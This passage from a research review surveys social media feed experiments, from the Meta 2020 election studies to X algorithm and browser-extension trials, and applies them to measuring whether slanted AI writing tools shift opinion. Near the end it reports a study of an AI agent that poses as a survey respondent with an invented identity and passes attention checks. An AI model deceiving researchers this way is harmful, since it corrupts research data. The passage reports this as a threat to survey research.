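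None of the eight main attitude measures changed detectably. The measures included affective polarization, ideological extremity, views of the candidates and beliefs about election misconduct. Seven of the eight estimates were within 0.03 SD of zero. The researchers also preregistered 272 tests for effects on particular groups, such as people with little digital literacy or those whose feeds had been especially like-minded. They found no such effects after adjusting for the number of tests.

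On 2 and 3 November, the day before the election and election day, a technical fault recorded in the logs briefly raised the treatment group's exposure to like-minded posts. The fault was too short to explain three months of null results, but a similar one could ruin a shorter experiment if it went unnoticed, so large trials need daily checks of what participants are seeing.

For ethical reasons, the researchers only reduced exposure to like-minded posts. They caution that increasing it might not have an equal and opposite effect. Removing a third of these posts may not soften the views of someone who already holds them firmly, but adding the same amount might harden the views of someone still forming them.

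### Paying people to leave the platforms

Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues (2024) made the largest change to people's use of social media. In *The effects of Facebook and Instagram on the 2020 election*, they paid people to deactivate their accounts before the election. Meta invited 10.6 million Facebook users, and 52,821 agreed to take part and were willing to deactivate. The main analysis covered 19,857 of them who used Facebook for more than 15 minutes a day. A parallel experiment on Instagram had 15,585 participants.

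The researchers randomly chose 27% of participants to receive $150 if they stayed away for the six weeks before election day. The rest, the control group, received $25 for staying away for one week. That week off was meant to make the two groups' experiences as similar as possible, so that dropout rates would be similar and participants would be less likely to guess what the researchers wanted to find. The results therefore describe the effect of the five remaining weeks, when only one group had an incentive to stay away.

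Participants could log back in at any time if they gave up the payment. On a given day, 15% to 20% of the deactivation group used the platform, compared with about 90% of the control group, a reduction of roughly 83%. Because the logs recorded each person's actual use, the researchers could estimate the complier effect, which here is the effect on people whom the payment persuaded to leave. They essentially divided the effect of the offer by about 0.83.

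People who left Facebook did not switch to better sources of news. Among participants who allowed app tracking, time on news apps rose by only about a minute a day, compared with about eight minutes on other social apps such as YouTube, Twitter and Snapchat, and two on Instagram. Participants without Facebook scored 0.098 SD lower on a test of recent news events. They seemed slightly better at recognizing misinformation, but the difference was not significant at the study's threshold.

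Deactivating Facebook reduced political participation by 0.167 SD, and deactivating Instagram reduced it by 0.090 SD. This was mainly because people posted less about politics and signed fewer petitions online, which is partly to be expected when they lose a place to post. Deactivating either platform had no detectable effect on voter turnout, in the survey or in official voting records, or on affective polarization, issue polarization or confidence in the election.

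The main exception to the null results was the effect on votes for Donald Trump. The researchers scored each participant 1 for reporting a vote for Trump, −1 for a vote for Joe Biden and 0 for anything else. Deactivating Facebook lowered the average score by 0.026, with a 95% interval from −0.046 to −0.005. This corresponds to a fall of about 1.2 percentage points in Trump's share of the two-party vote within the sample, which would be enough to matter in a close election.

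The interval excludes zero, but the researchers had preregistered a stricter test because they had eight main outcomes on each of two platforms. If deactivation had affected none of these 16 outcomes and the tests were independent, there would still be about a 21% chance of at least one result as strong as this one. The researchers therefore converted the P-values into Q-values, which control the expected share of false positives among results declared significant. The result for Trump votes had a P-value of 0.015 but a Q-value of 0.076, slightly above the preregistered threshold of 0.05.

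Several other estimates were in the same direction, including small declines in support for Republicans in state elections, though none of these was significant either. The result also held under worst-case assumptions about bias from people dropping out. But views of Trump himself hardly changed. Given the usual link between liking Trump and voting for him, Allcott and colleagues would have expected a change in votes of about 0.008, less than a third of their estimate. The result is therefore best treated as a reason to test the same outcome again. A future study that preregistered vote choice as its only main outcome would not need such a strict correction, which is a good argument for choosing very few main outcomes in a trial of a writing tool.

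### Removing political ads

In March 2026, Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues published the project's newest experiment, *The Effects of Political Advertising on Facebook and Instagram*, in *Nature Human Behaviour*. They recruited 36,906 Facebook users and 25,925 Instagram users and removed political ads from the feeds of a random subset for the six weeks before the election. They found no detectable effect on knowledge, polarization, confidence in the election, participation, views of the candidates or turnout. This was true for Democrats and Republicans separately, so opposite effects on the two parties were not cancelling out.

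A likely explanation is that most presidential ads targeted the party's own supporters, who had little room to become more favourable, and that the most common type of ad asked for money. If those fundraising appeals were working, removing the ads might have been expected to reduce campaign contributions, but there was no detectable reduction.

In one respect, ads resemble a slanted writing tool more than the other treatments do, because someone designs them to push people in a particular direction. But two campaigns were advertising against each other, and users could easily recognize the ads as attempts to influence them. A slanted writing tool might have no opponent, and its users might not easily recognize its influence.

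### Large changes in the feed, little change in attitudes

| Treatment | Participants | Duration | Change in exposure or use | Political attitudes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newest posts first | Over 20,000 on Facebook and a similar number on Instagram | 3 months | 21% less time on Facebook; untrustworthy content up by more than two thirds | No detectable change in polarization |
| No reshared posts | Drawn from 193,880 Facebook users who consented | 3 months | Political news down from 6.2% to 2.5% of the feed | No detectable change in polarization |
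| Fewer like-minded posts | 23,377 on Facebook | 3 months | Like-minded share down from 53.7% to 36.2% | No detectable change on eight measures |
| Deactivation | 19,857 on Facebook; 15,585 on Instagram | 6 weeks, against 1 week for controls | Daily use down by about 83% | No detectable change in polarization; possible fall in Trump votes on Facebook |
| No political ads | 36,906 on Facebook; 25,925 on Instagram | 6 weeks | Political ads removed | No detectable change |

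When the first papers came out, Stroud and Tucker acknowledged that they could not explain this pattern. In the Center for Social Media and Politics' *First Four Papers from US 2020 Facebook & Instagram Research Election Study*, they suggested that the changes might have been too brief, that people had already used the platforms for many years, or that people also get information elsewhere.

Some data support the last explanation. Nyhan and colleagues found that political content made up only 6.9% of the median Facebook user's feed. In the deactivation experiment, people who left a platform reported getting political information from other sources about 25 times a week, only one time fewer than the control group. A presidential campaign reaches people through so many channels that even a complete break from Facebook removes only part of their exposure to it. An effect could be easier to detect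 on a less prominent issue that people hear little about elsewhere.

According to the ADM+S Centre, Meta's president of global affairs, Nick Clegg, said the research showed that the company's algorithms have no detectable impact on polarization, political attitudes or beliefs. This goes further than the evidence, because the feed experiments compared one version of Facebook with another, among people who had mostly used it for years. Deactivation comes closer to measuring the platform's own influence, but only on individuals whose friends, news outlets and politicians all kept using it. Messing, who used to work at Facebook, also considers the data too noisy to detect small effects that could build up over time.

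The null results are weaker evidence about writing tools than they may appear. Reducing like-minded posts takes liberal material away from liberals and conservative material away from conservatives, so the researchers looked for a change in how far apart the two sides were. A slanted writing tool would push users of both parties in the same direction, so a trial would look for a shift in their average opinion on a specific issue. People also scroll past most posts in a feed, whereas a writing tool intervenes while they are working out what to say. But few people write about politics in a given week, so many users of a slanted tool would see much less political material from it than these feed experiments altered.

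### The dispute over emergency changes

The control group's feed changed during the experiments. Around the 2020 election, Meta introduced 63 temporary "break-glass" changes to Facebook's ranking algorithm, many of them intended to limit false claims of voter fraud. Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues argue in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?* (2024) that readers of the chronological-feed study could not have known this, because the paper did not report the changes. Readers might therefore conclude that Facebook's usual algorithm protects people from misinformation, when emergency measures had produced part of the effect.

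Bagchi and colleagues estimated the size of that part using a separate Meta dataset on how often people viewed links to news articles. Between election day and early March 2021, the share of those views that went to untrustworthy outlets was about 24% lower than at other times. The original experiment found that the algorithmic feed contained 40.9% less untrustworthy content than the chronological one. But the two studies define untrustworthy content differently. Bagchi and colleagues used an outside organization's ratings of news sites, whereas the experiment counted posts from any source with at least two reports for misinformation.

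As a rough calculation, suppose the emergency measures caused the whole 24% drop, began on election day and had no effect on the chronological feed. They would then have covered 51 of the experiment's 91 days. Without them, the algorithmic feed would have contained about 32% less untrustworthy content than the chronological feed over the whole period, instead of 41%. On these assumptions, the measures inflated the difference but did not cause most of it. The actual timing is less clear. Courthouse News dates the measures to the start of November, but *Changes to the Facebook Algorithm Decreased News Visibility Between 2021-2024* (2025) lists worldwide changes to the feed algorithm on 29 September and on four dates in October. Bagchi and colleagues note that the public does not know when most of the 63 changes took effect.

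In their reply, the original researchers acknowledged that their results "might have been different" if Facebook had changed its algorithm in another way, the ADM+S Centre reports. Their paper had already cautioned more generally that a different ranking system could have produced different results. The reply is reasonable as far as the comparison itself is concerned, because the experiment correctly measured the difference between a chronological feed and the feed Facebook was running that autumn. However, the experiment cannot show what would have happened with the feed Facebook ran in an ordinary month.

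The dispute's implications for the attitude results are less clear. Both surveys behind those results took place after election day, when the emergency measures were probably at their strongest. If Facebook's usual algorithm does polarize people, the measures may have temporarily stopped it from doing so in the control group, leaving no polarizing effect for the chronological feed to reduce. But the measures also widened the gap in misinformation between the groups, and even this larger gap had no detectable effect on polarization. Meta did not randomize the emergency measures, so the experiment cannot show which of these matters more.

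Researchers preregister their experiments, but platforms do not have to announce changes to their algorithms, an asymmetry that Bagchi and colleagues say underlies the dispute. A company that knows it is under study could even improve its product while the study lasts. This problem would be worse for a writing tool, because a provider can replace the underlying model overnight and change the slant of every suggestion. A trial would need regular tests of the tool on a standard set of drafts, as well as a contract that fixes the model version in both groups or at least a dated record of every change.

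## Feed experiments run without the platform's help

Most platforms never agree to an experiment, and one that does can still change its product halfway through. Researchers can randomize feeds without the platform's permission in two ways. They can pay people to use a setting that the platform already offers, or ask people to install software that reorders the feed before it appears on screen. Experiments using each method have detected small shifts in political attitudes, which the Meta experiments mostly did not.

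### Paying people to use a setting

In 2023, X (formerly Twitter) let users choose between two feeds. The default, "For you", used an algorithm to reorder posts and add some from accounts the user did not follow. "Following" showed only posts from followed accounts, newest first. In the experiment reported in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026), the polling company YouGov asked American X users which feed they already used, then randomly assigned each of them to one of the two. Participants earned $2.50 for staying on that feed for about seven weeks and returning for a final survey, which 4,965 people completed.

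The researchers could not see most participants' settings, so they asked. About 85% said they had kept to their assigned feed always or most of the time. A smaller group ran a browser extension that recorded the setting, and 89% of them were on their assigned feed.

Participants started from different feeds, so random assignment produced two experiments. Of the 1,206 who had been using the chronological feed, 580 switched to the algorithmic one and 626 stayed. Of the 3,759 who had been using the algorithmic feed, 1,841 switched to the chronological one and 1,918 stayed. Gauthier and colleagues could therefore measure the effect of switching the algorithm on as well as off, whereas the Meta researchers had only switched it off.

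The final survey asked about policy priorities, the criminal investigations into Donald Trump and the war in Ukraine. The researchers combined the answers into an index of political attitudes. Switching the algorithm on moved this index by 0.12 SD in a conservative direction, with a 95% interval from 0.04 to 0.21. Switching it off moved the index by 0.017 SD, also in a conservative direction, but this estimate was not statistically distinguishable from zero.

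Moving to the algorithmic feed changed people's views on issues in the news, but neither switch detectably affected partisanship or affective polarization (how people felt about the other party). Republicans and independents seemed to account for most of the shift, while Democrats hardly moved, but the sample was too small to compare these groups reliably.

### Why switching off might not undo the effect

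To see what the algorithm promoted, the researchers asked participants to run an extension that saved the first 100 posts in each of their two feeds. A language model then labelled the posts. Conservative posts were about 20% more common in the algorithmic feed than in the chronological one, and liberal posts about 3% more common. Posts from political activists were 27% more common, while posts from news organizations were 58% less common.

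X's algorithm could have had this effect without X intending it. In Science Media Centre Spain's *Study shows X's (Twitter) algorithm moves users towards more conservative political positions* (2026), the computer scientist Walter Quattrociocchi argues that the algorithm promotes whatever holds attention, which in this setting happened to be more conservative content. The feed data fit this explanation, since posts in the algorithmic feed averaged 13,212 likes, compared with 2,781 in the chronological feed.

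Gauthier and colleagues propose that the effect lasts because people start following accounts that the algorithm has shown them. They collected lists of followed accounts from 2,387 participants. Among those who started on the chronological feed, 11.7% of those who switched to the algorithmic feed followed a conservative account by the end, compared with 8.0% of those who stayed. Switching the algorithm off did not change whom people followed. A user who returns to the chronological feed would therefore keep seeing posts from accounts they found through the algorithm.

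The content of the chronological feeds supports this. By the end of the study, the share of posts from conservative accounts in the chronological feed was 9 percentage points higher for people who had switched to the algorithm than for people who had not. This comparison comes from the few hundred participants who ran the extension after the final survey, so the size of the difference is uncertain.

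New follows probably explain little of the original shift in attitudes. Fewer than one user in 25 followed a conservative account because of the switch, although people who already followed some may have added more. Everyone who switched also saw recommended posts for seven weeks, which could have influenced them directly. The follows matter more for explaining why switching off does not reverse the effect. But the researchers did not switch anyone on and then off again. They infer that the effect lasts by comparing two different groups of people.

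### The rival explanation

People who use the chronological feed have rejected the default, and they may respond differently to the same posts. In this study, they were slightly older than users of the algorithmic feed, more likely to be white and to have a degree, and more likely to use X for news. Perhaps the algorithm persuades this kind of user and has little effect on everyone else. Switching it off would then change little for the other users.

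Gauthier and colleagues tested this explanation in two ways. They reweighted each set of users to match the other's characteristics, and the asymmetry remained. They also used those characteristics to predict which feed each person would have chosen. If the type of person explained the result, the effects should have varied with this prediction, but they did not vary detectably. Both tests depend on what the survey measured, and they acknowledge that an unmeasured trait, such as a desire for control, could influence both the choice of feed and the response to it.

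The average answers of the four groups offer another clue:

| Answer in the final survey | Stayed chronological | Switched on | Stayed algorithmic | Switched off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Investigations into Trump are unacceptable | 19.6% | 25.2% | 23.4% | 22.4% |
| Unfavourable to President Zelensky of Ukraine | 33.4% | 40.9% | 41.0% | 40.2% |
| Average share of Republican policy priorities | 37.8% | 42.5% | 43.3% | 44.3% |

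The three groups that had recently used the algorithm resemble one another and differ from the people who stayed on the chronological feed. A lasting effect of exposure would produce this pattern. But the experiment randomized users only within each starting feed, and users who started on different feeds would probably have differed somewhat even if X had never had an algorithm.

Earlier exposure also complicates the lasting-effect explanation. Twitter introduced its algorithm in 2016, so many users of the chronological feed had probably tried the algorithmic one before leaving it. If exposure always had a lasting effect, these users should already have shown it before the experiment. One possible answer is that the feed had changed since they tried it, because Elon Musk had bought the company less than a year before the experiment.

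The asymmetry is unlikely to be due to chance. The 95% interval for switching off runs from about −0.03 to 0.06 SD, so it excludes a liberal shift of 0.12 SD. The size of the effect of switching on is less certain because that experiment had about a third as many participants. The true effect could be as small as a third of the estimate or nearly twice as large. The researchers based their sample size on their budget and did not calculate beforehand how small an effect it could detect.

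A further experiment could separate the two explanations by moving chronological users to the algorithm for seven weeks and then returning a random half of them to the chronological feed. If the returned users' views then stayed the same, the effect would be lasting. Until someone runs this experiment, persistence is plausible and has some support, but the difference between the two kinds of user remains a serious alternative.

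The same problem would arise with a writing tool. Removing a slanted tool from people who have used it for a year might not change their views, even if the tool had shifted those views in the first month. Giving the tool to people who don't have it avoids this problem, but if it is on by default, the people without it are mostly those who turned it off.

### Reordering the feed in the browser

Paying people to change a setting can only test feeds that a platform already offers. A browser extension, a small program that people add to Chrome or a similar browser, lets researchers test feeds of their own design. When a participant opens the site, the platform sends a batch of posts to the browser. The extension intercepts the batch and passes it to the researchers' server, where software scores each post and reorders the batch. The extension then displays the result as if it had come from the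 platform. Participants in the control group wait just as long but see the original order, so a slower feed cannot explain any difference between the groups.

These experiments do not need the platform's agreement. Two political communication researchers, one of whom co-led the Meta project, welcome the method for this reason in *Platform-independent experiments on social media* (Allen and Tucker, 2025). They note that platforms rarely collaborate and that later changes to a platform can invalidate an experiment's findings. An extension solves only the first problem, but it makes it easier to repeat an experiment after a change.

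In *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (2024; revised version published in *Science*, 2025), Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues used an extension on X in the summer of 2024 to change only people's exposure to hostile political posts. A language model checked each political post for eight attitudes, including hostility to the other party, support for undemocratic practices and opposition to cooperation between the parties. The researchers counted a post as hostile if it expressed at least four of them. Such posts made up about 11% of participants' feeds.

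The study had 1,256 participants and lasted ten days. For the first three days, the extension only recorded what people saw. For the next seven, it moved hostile posts far down the feed for some participants and inserted extra ones for others. Each of these groups had its own control group. The researchers could not search X for posts to insert, so they took them from other participants' feeds.

The day after the experiment ended, participants rated their feelings towards the other party from 0 (very cold) to 100 (very warm). Those who had seen fewer hostile posts were 2.11 degrees warmer than their control group, with a 95% interval from 0.15 to 4.06. Those who had seen more were 2.48 degrees colder, with an interval from 0.17 to 4.79. Each interval only just excludes zero, but the two experiments had different participants, and two such results in the predicted directions would rarely occur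 by chance.

One treatment reduced hostile posts by 91% and the other increased them by 23%, yet the estimated effects were about the same size. If each post had the same influence, the reduction should have had about four times the effect of the increase. The intervals are wide enough to allow for such a difference, so the study is better evidence of the effect's direction than of how its size depends on the number of posts.

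Participants probably didn't guess what the researchers were testing. About three quarters said they had noticed no effect on their experience of X, and the others guessed at changes the researchers had not made. In short surveys inside the feed, people also reported feeling less angry and sad when they saw fewer hostile posts, but the survey after the experiment found no difference in emotions. Piccardi and colleagues did not test whether the change in feelings towards the other party lasted any longer.

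The participants were also unusually well suited to the treatment. They used X on a computer, and the researchers excluded anyone whose feed contained less than 5% political content, about a quarter of the people they screened. The average effect on all X users would probably be smaller.

### Five ranking systems on three platforms

*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) extended the method to Facebook, X and Reddit at once. Its organizers invited other researchers to propose ranking systems that might reduce conflict between the parties, and a panel of academics judged the entries. Three of the five systems came from this competition, and the organizers chose the other two. The experiment ran from September 2024 to February 2025, which included a presidential election. The researchers assigned each participant to one system or to a control group for the whole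 period.

| Ranking system | What it changed | Effect on affective polarization |
|---|---|---|
| Uprank Bridging | Moved up posts and comments that showed qualities such as compassion, curiosity and reasoning | −0.015 SD |
| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | Did the same, and moved down insults, threats and moral outrage | −0.042 SD |
| Challenging Stereotypes | Replaced political posts with ones that defied stereotypes of either party | −0.020 SD |
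| Diverse Approval | Replaced political posts with ones that a language model expected supporters of both parties to value | −0.011 SD |
| Add News | Added posts from 95 reliable news outlets with a range of political leanings | −0.044 SD |

The main preregistered analysis combined all five systems. Together they reduced affective polarization by 0.027 SD, with a 95% interval from about 0.003 to 0.05. The separate intervals for Add News and for the system that moved toxic posts down also exclude zero. The experiment was not precise enough to show that these two work better than the rest.

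The overall result is less secure than it first appears. The study had ten main outcomes, and the P-value for polarization is not adjusted for this. The polarization index combined ratings on the 0–100 scale with questions about having friends in each party. On the scale alone, the gap between people's warmth towards their own party and the other party fell by about 1.5 degrees, but the interval includes zero.

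Stray and colleagues describe their 1.5 degrees as similar to the 2.1 degrees in Piccardi's experiment, but the two figures measure different things. Piccardi and colleagues measured only warmth towards the other party. In Stray and colleagues' larger study, about half of the fall in polarization came from people feeling cooler towards their own party, and the change in feelings towards the other party was not detectable on its own. Both studies show that changing a feed can slightly reduce affective polarization, but the larger one is not a close replication of Piccardi's.

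The treatment also reached only a small part of what people saw. The extension had no effect on phones, and people could join with as little as 30% of their social media use on a computer. Participants spent an average of under nine minutes a day on the three sites in the browser where the extension ran. In Piccardi's study, people had X open in front of them for about 44 minutes a day. A platform that made the same changes in its own app would reach much more of each person's use and might have a larger effect.

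However, participants in the treatment groups reported slightly worse experiences on social media, an effect of 0.038 SD that was statistically stronger than the one on polarization. They spent a little less time on Facebook and Reddit and a little more on X.

### How many people the result rests on

The headline sample is 9,386 people, but the paper's group sizes add up to 9,709. The supplementary material explains most of the difference. The larger number seems to include everyone who kept the extension for at least a week, while the smaller one includes only those who had also completed the first survey. In another table, however, the number who kept the extension for a week is 9,701. Also, of the 17,095 people who installed the extension, 16,823 completed the first survey. That leaves only 272 who did not, fewer than the 323 needed to explain the gap. These discrepancies are too small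 to affect the results much.

The number of people who answered later surveys matters far more. The survey just before the election received 5,700 responses, and the last one, in January 2025, received 3,739. That is 40% of the headline sample of 9,386, whereas the researchers had planned for up to 80% to remain. According to the supplementary material, 53% of the sample completed at least one of the two later surveys. The analysis tracks how each person's answers changed, so people who answered only the first survey contribute nothing to the estimate, which therefore rests on about 5,000 people.

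People in the treatment and control groups answered at almost the same rate, which makes it less likely that dropout created the effect. But those who kept answering may react to a feed differently from those who stopped, and comparing response rates cannot rule this out.

The treatment behind the attitude results was also shorter than the six months in the study's description. Technical problems delayed three of the systems until October, and on Facebook they began on 21 October, about a week before the pre-election survey opened. By the last survey, participants had had an altered feed for between just under three months and just over four months, depending on the system and platform. The estimate averages the two surveys, so it partly reflects quite short exposure.

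Recruiting without a platform's help cost more than $400,000, most of which was spent on finding people rather than paying them for surveys. The researchers screened more than 250,000 people through over a dozen market research companies, and 3.7% of them ended up in the sample. The researchers believe they used up most of the industry's supply of participants for several weeks, so a larger budget might not have bought a much larger sample. Many participants also misunderstood when they would be paid, which may be one reason so many removed the extension within days.

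An extension could probably replace a writing tool's suggestions in the same way, since these also pass through the browser. But it would miss everything people write on their phones, and a study would need many more recruits than a feed experiment to find enough people who write about politics.

### Why these experiments found movement

The direction of the switch may explain why Gauthier and colleagues found an effect on political attitudes when the Meta researchers did not. Meta's experiment moved people who were used to the algorithm to a chronological feed, and the X experiment also found no effect from that switch. But direction cannot explain the results of the browser experiments, which altered the feeds of established users and still detected a change.

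Those experiments targeted content more precisely. Nyhan and colleagues moved posts down the feed according to who had posted them, whereas Piccardi and colleagues selected posts for the hostility they expressed. Ranking for engagement also tends to promote such hostile posts. *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (Milli and colleagues, 2025) found that posts shown by Twitter's algorithm were 0.24 SD more hostile towards the other side than those in a chronological feed. But Facebook's chronological feed also reduced uncivil posts, among other changes, without a detectable effect on polarization.

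The platform may matter because X is much more political. About half of the posts that Gauthier's participants saved were political, compared with 6.9% of the median Facebook user's feed in 2020, although the two studies defined political content differently. The results from the five ranking systems give this explanation mixed support. When everyone who had used X before the treatment began is excluded, the fall in polarization shrinks to 0.015 SD and is no longer detectable. But when only those who used X for more than five minutes a week are excluded, the estimate remains 0.027 SD. If X were responsible, excluding its heavier users should have reduced the effect.

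Timing is a weaker explanation. The Meta experiments took place around a presidential election, whereas the X experiment ran in the summer of 2023, more than a year before the next such election. But the five-system study continued through the 2024 campaign and still found an effect.

Much of the apparent disagreement probably arises because the studies measured different outcomes. Their results on affective polarization differ less than their conclusions suggest. The fall of 0.027 SD is about as small as many of the estimates that the Meta researchers reported as null results. Gauthier and colleagues also found no change in affective polarization, and would have reported a null result if they had measured only that and partisanship. They found shifts in opinion because they also asked about unfolding events, such as the investigations into Trump. People may change their minds about such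 events more easily than about which party they support.

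## Measuring opinion when the tool also writes the text

Researchers can detect a change in opinion only if they measure something the treatment can change during the study. The feed experiments measured several kinds of outcome, with very different results.

### Which opinions moved in the feed experiments

| Outcome | What researchers measured | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Affective polarization | Warmth towards each party, usually from 0 to 100 | No detectable change in the Meta experiments or after either switch on X; small changes in the browser experiments |
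| Issue polarization | How far apart the parties' supporters are on policy | No detectable change in the Meta experiments |
| Policy priorities | Which problems people consider most important | Conservative shift of 0.11 SD after switching X's algorithm on |
| Views of current events | Opinions on the Trump investigations and the war in Ukraine | Shifts of 0.08 and 0.12 SD after the same switch |
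| Knowledge | Questions about recent news | Lower without reshared posts and without Facebook |
| Turnout | Survey answers and official voting records | No detectable change when people left a platform or stopped seeing political ads |

Feelings about the parties hardly moved, which would not surprise people who test changes to online products. Iyer and Schroeder (2023) argue in *What Can We Learn from the First Studies...* that people have fairly stable attitudes on anything they consider important, and that changing one source of information for a few months while the others stay the same rarely shifts those attitudes enough to measure. They cite an internal Facebook study with a larger sample, in which big changes to the algorithm had no detectable effect on users' well-being. The researchers who ran that study concluded that they should ask about specific experiences with content instead.

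Iyer and Schroeder recommend asking about both experiences and attitudes. In a trial of a writing tool, researchers could ask whether the tool had recently suggested an argument the user hadn't thought of. If hardly anyone remembered one, the treatment may have been too weak to test the hypothesis. But the answers would not show whether anyone had changed their mind.

The case against more flexible measures is that they may record brief or trivial changes. Someone who has just seen many posts about inflation may rank it as a more important problem without changing their view of what to do about it. People who have never thought about standardized testing may answer with the last argument they read. A shift of 0.1 SD on such a question could disappear within a week and affect nothing they do.

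This is a good reason to check how long a shift lasts, but it doesn't justify relying on party feelings. A tool that slants posts about AI in schools would not obviously change how warmly people feel towards Republicans. The main outcome should be a person's position on the issue the tool slants, with party feelings as a secondary measure. Researchers can also ask beforehand how much each issue matters to the person. Röttger and colleagues asked their writers this, and the median rating was 65 out of 100. Their main results held when they excluded issues that writers cared little or knew little about.

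### Expressed and held opinion

Measuring opinion from users' posts fails when the treatment is a writing tool. The tool produced some of the words, so a change in the text may not reflect any change in the writer's opinion. Researchers have often used this method with social media, and it would be inexpensive because a platform already has millions of posts.

In the earlier example of a slanted "improve" button and AI in schools, suppose everyone in both groups publishes a post on the subject, and a classifier scores each post from 0 (against) to 100 (in favour). In the control group, posts match their writers' opinions and average 50. In the treatment group, half of the posts go through the button, which adds 12 points to each. That group's posts average 56, although nobody in it has changed their mind. If the scores have an SD of 25, an analyst who saw only the posts would report that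 the button had shifted opinion by 0.24 SD.

Now suppose the button adds only 8 points to a post, but using it makes the group 2 points more favourable to AI in schools on average. The posts again average 56:

50 + 2 + (0.5 × 8) = 56

The published posts have the same average in both cases, so an analyst cannot tell from them whether the writer effect is zero or 2 points. If the platform saved what users typed before pressing the button, those drafts would average 50 in one case and 52 in the other. However, people may write rougher or blunter drafts when they expect a tool to fix them. Inline completion has no separate draft, because the suggestions appear while the person is typing.

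The gap between expressed and held opinion is large in practice. In the social media experiment by Jakesch and colleagues, the assistants shifted the posts by about 0.5 SD but the writers' survey answers by only about 0.2 SD. An analyst who treated the posts as evidence of belief would have overestimated the effect on writers' opinions by a factor of more than two.

Writers' approval of a text is weak evidence that it conveys their views. In the main study by Röttger and colleagues, in 52% of the cases where writers preferred the AI paragraph, they said it reflected their opinion better than their own paragraph did. But when the researchers compared readers' impressions with the writers' own answers to the same questions, the impressions were less accurate for the AI-assisted text.

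AI assistance also made the writers seem more alike. The SD of their perceived confidence was 24.1 points for human text and 20.5 for AI-assisted text. The same 7.8-point increase equals 0.32 of the first SD or 0.38 of the second, so researchers who measure text should use the control group's SD throughout. Published posts are the right measure of what reaches readers, but not of what writers believe.

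### Measures the tool cannot write

A survey outside the platform with fixed answers solves most of this problem, because the tool cannot complete or rephrase a number from 0 to 100. A separate polling company could send the survey, which would also make participants less likely to connect it with the writing tool.

A later writing task could show whether a change in attitude carries over into people's own words. Researchers would ask both groups to write a paragraph in a plain text box, and raters who didn't know each writer's group would judge the position it took. *Recognising, Anticipating, and Mitigating LLM Pollution of Online Behavioural Research* (Rilla, Werner and colleagues, 2025) describes *residual spillover*, in which AI-suggested wording can affect people's language after they stop using the tool. To reduce this risk, the raters should ignore tone and vocabulary as far as they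 can.

Behaviour is harder to dismiss as passing than a survey answer. Researchers could give each participant five dollars to divide between two charities on opposite sides of an issue, or invite them to sign a petition. Donating costs money, so people are less likely to do it just to please a researcher. But the action must be equally easy for people with and without the writing tool. Those with the tool may send more letters to politicians because the letters take less effort, even if their views haven't changed. Few people donate or sign anything in a given month, so these outcomes work better as a check on the survey than as a replacement for it.

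For all of these measures, researchers could survey one random part of the sample within a day of a writing session and a different part several weeks later, so that an early answer can't influence a later one. A third survey, some weeks after the tool had been switched off for everyone, would show whether any effect lasted without it.

### Baselines and guessing the purpose

Asking participants for their opinions before the experiment can make the estimate much more precise. If their answers before and after have a correlation of 0.7, adjusting for the earlier answer leaves 1 − 0.7² = 0.51 of the variance, so about half as many participants can provide the same precision.

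Asking for people's opinions just before they write may make them stick to those answers. The recalled opinions that Jakesch and colleagues used instead are a poor substitute, because the assistants shifted them by 0.14 SD. If recalled and current opinions were on the same scale and varied equally, subtracting the recalled opinion would have removed more than half of the positive assistant's 0.22 SD effect. Measuring opinions several weeks earlier, as in the second autocomplete experiment, is much safer. A large trial could also leave the key question out of the baseline for a random tenth of participants and check whether the tool affects them differently.

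Participants who guess a study's purpose may give the answer they think the researchers want, which psychologists call a demand effect. To reduce this effect, Jakesch and colleagues placed other questions between the writing task and the main attitude question. Including unrelated topics also helps, as in the autocomplete experiments that Dolan describes. On a platform, weeks of ordinary use would separate most of the writing from the survey, so the connection between them should be less obvious than in a ten-minute task.

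Researchers should still ask participants at the end what they thought the study was about, but should not exclude everyone who guessed correctly. The tool may affect who guesses correctly, in which case the remaining members of the two groups would no longer be comparable.

### When more people drop out of one group

Unequal dropout can also bias the comparison. If users who dislike the tool's slant are more likely to leave the study, those who remain will look more favourable to its position even if nobody has changed their mind.

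Gauthier and colleagues faced a mild version of this problem. Among participants who had to switch feeds, 22.7% dropped out, compared with 20.9% of those who could stay on the same one. The researchers used *Lee bounds*, which show how much the missing participants could have changed the result. The method assumes that the treatment pushes people only towards dropping out or only towards staying.

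Of the people who kept their feed, 79.1% finished the study, compared with 77.3% of those who switched. The 1.8-point difference equals about 2.3% of the finishers in the first group. To get the lower and upper bounds, the researcher calculates the effect twice, once without the 2.3% of those finishers with the highest scores and once without the 2.3% with the lowest.

If scores follow a bell curve, removing the top or bottom 2.3% moves the group's average by about 0.055 SD. An effect of 0.12 SD would therefore have bounds of roughly 0.065 and 0.175, before allowing for chance. Gauthier and colleagues found that their conclusions held under their own bounds.

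A platform trial of a writing tool would have less room for error, because its average effect could be as small as 0.02 SD. The same difference in dropout would put one bound well below zero and the other well above it. To keep the bounds within 0.01 SD of the estimate, the two groups' dropout rates could differ by only about a quarter of a percentage point. A large sample doesn't narrow these bounds, so part of the budget should go towards finding people who stop answering. Giving both groups the same payments and reminders would also help.

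### Survey answers written by chatbots

A survey outside the platform is useful only if people answer it themselves. *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research* (Westwood, 2025) describes an AI agent built to complete surveys while keeping up an invented identity. Using OpenAI's o4-mini, which newer models have since overtaken, the agent passed 99.8% of 6,000 attention checks. When asked to guess the purpose of a well-known experiment on support for military strikes, it was right about 85% of the time in one condition and 96% in the other. Such an agent could produce answers that fit the hypothesis, as human respondents do when there is a demand effect.

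Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026), in *Reply to Westwood*, consider the threat overstated because completing one survey is much easier than maintaining a believable account with a survey company, which can check devices and compare behaviour across many studies. One of them works for Prolific and another used to advise it, but the distinction is sound. According to Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?*, a study funded by Prolific flagged fewer than 1% of about 4,800 responses from 12 companies but about 16% of 400 from a thirteenth, so the source of participants seems to matter a great deal.

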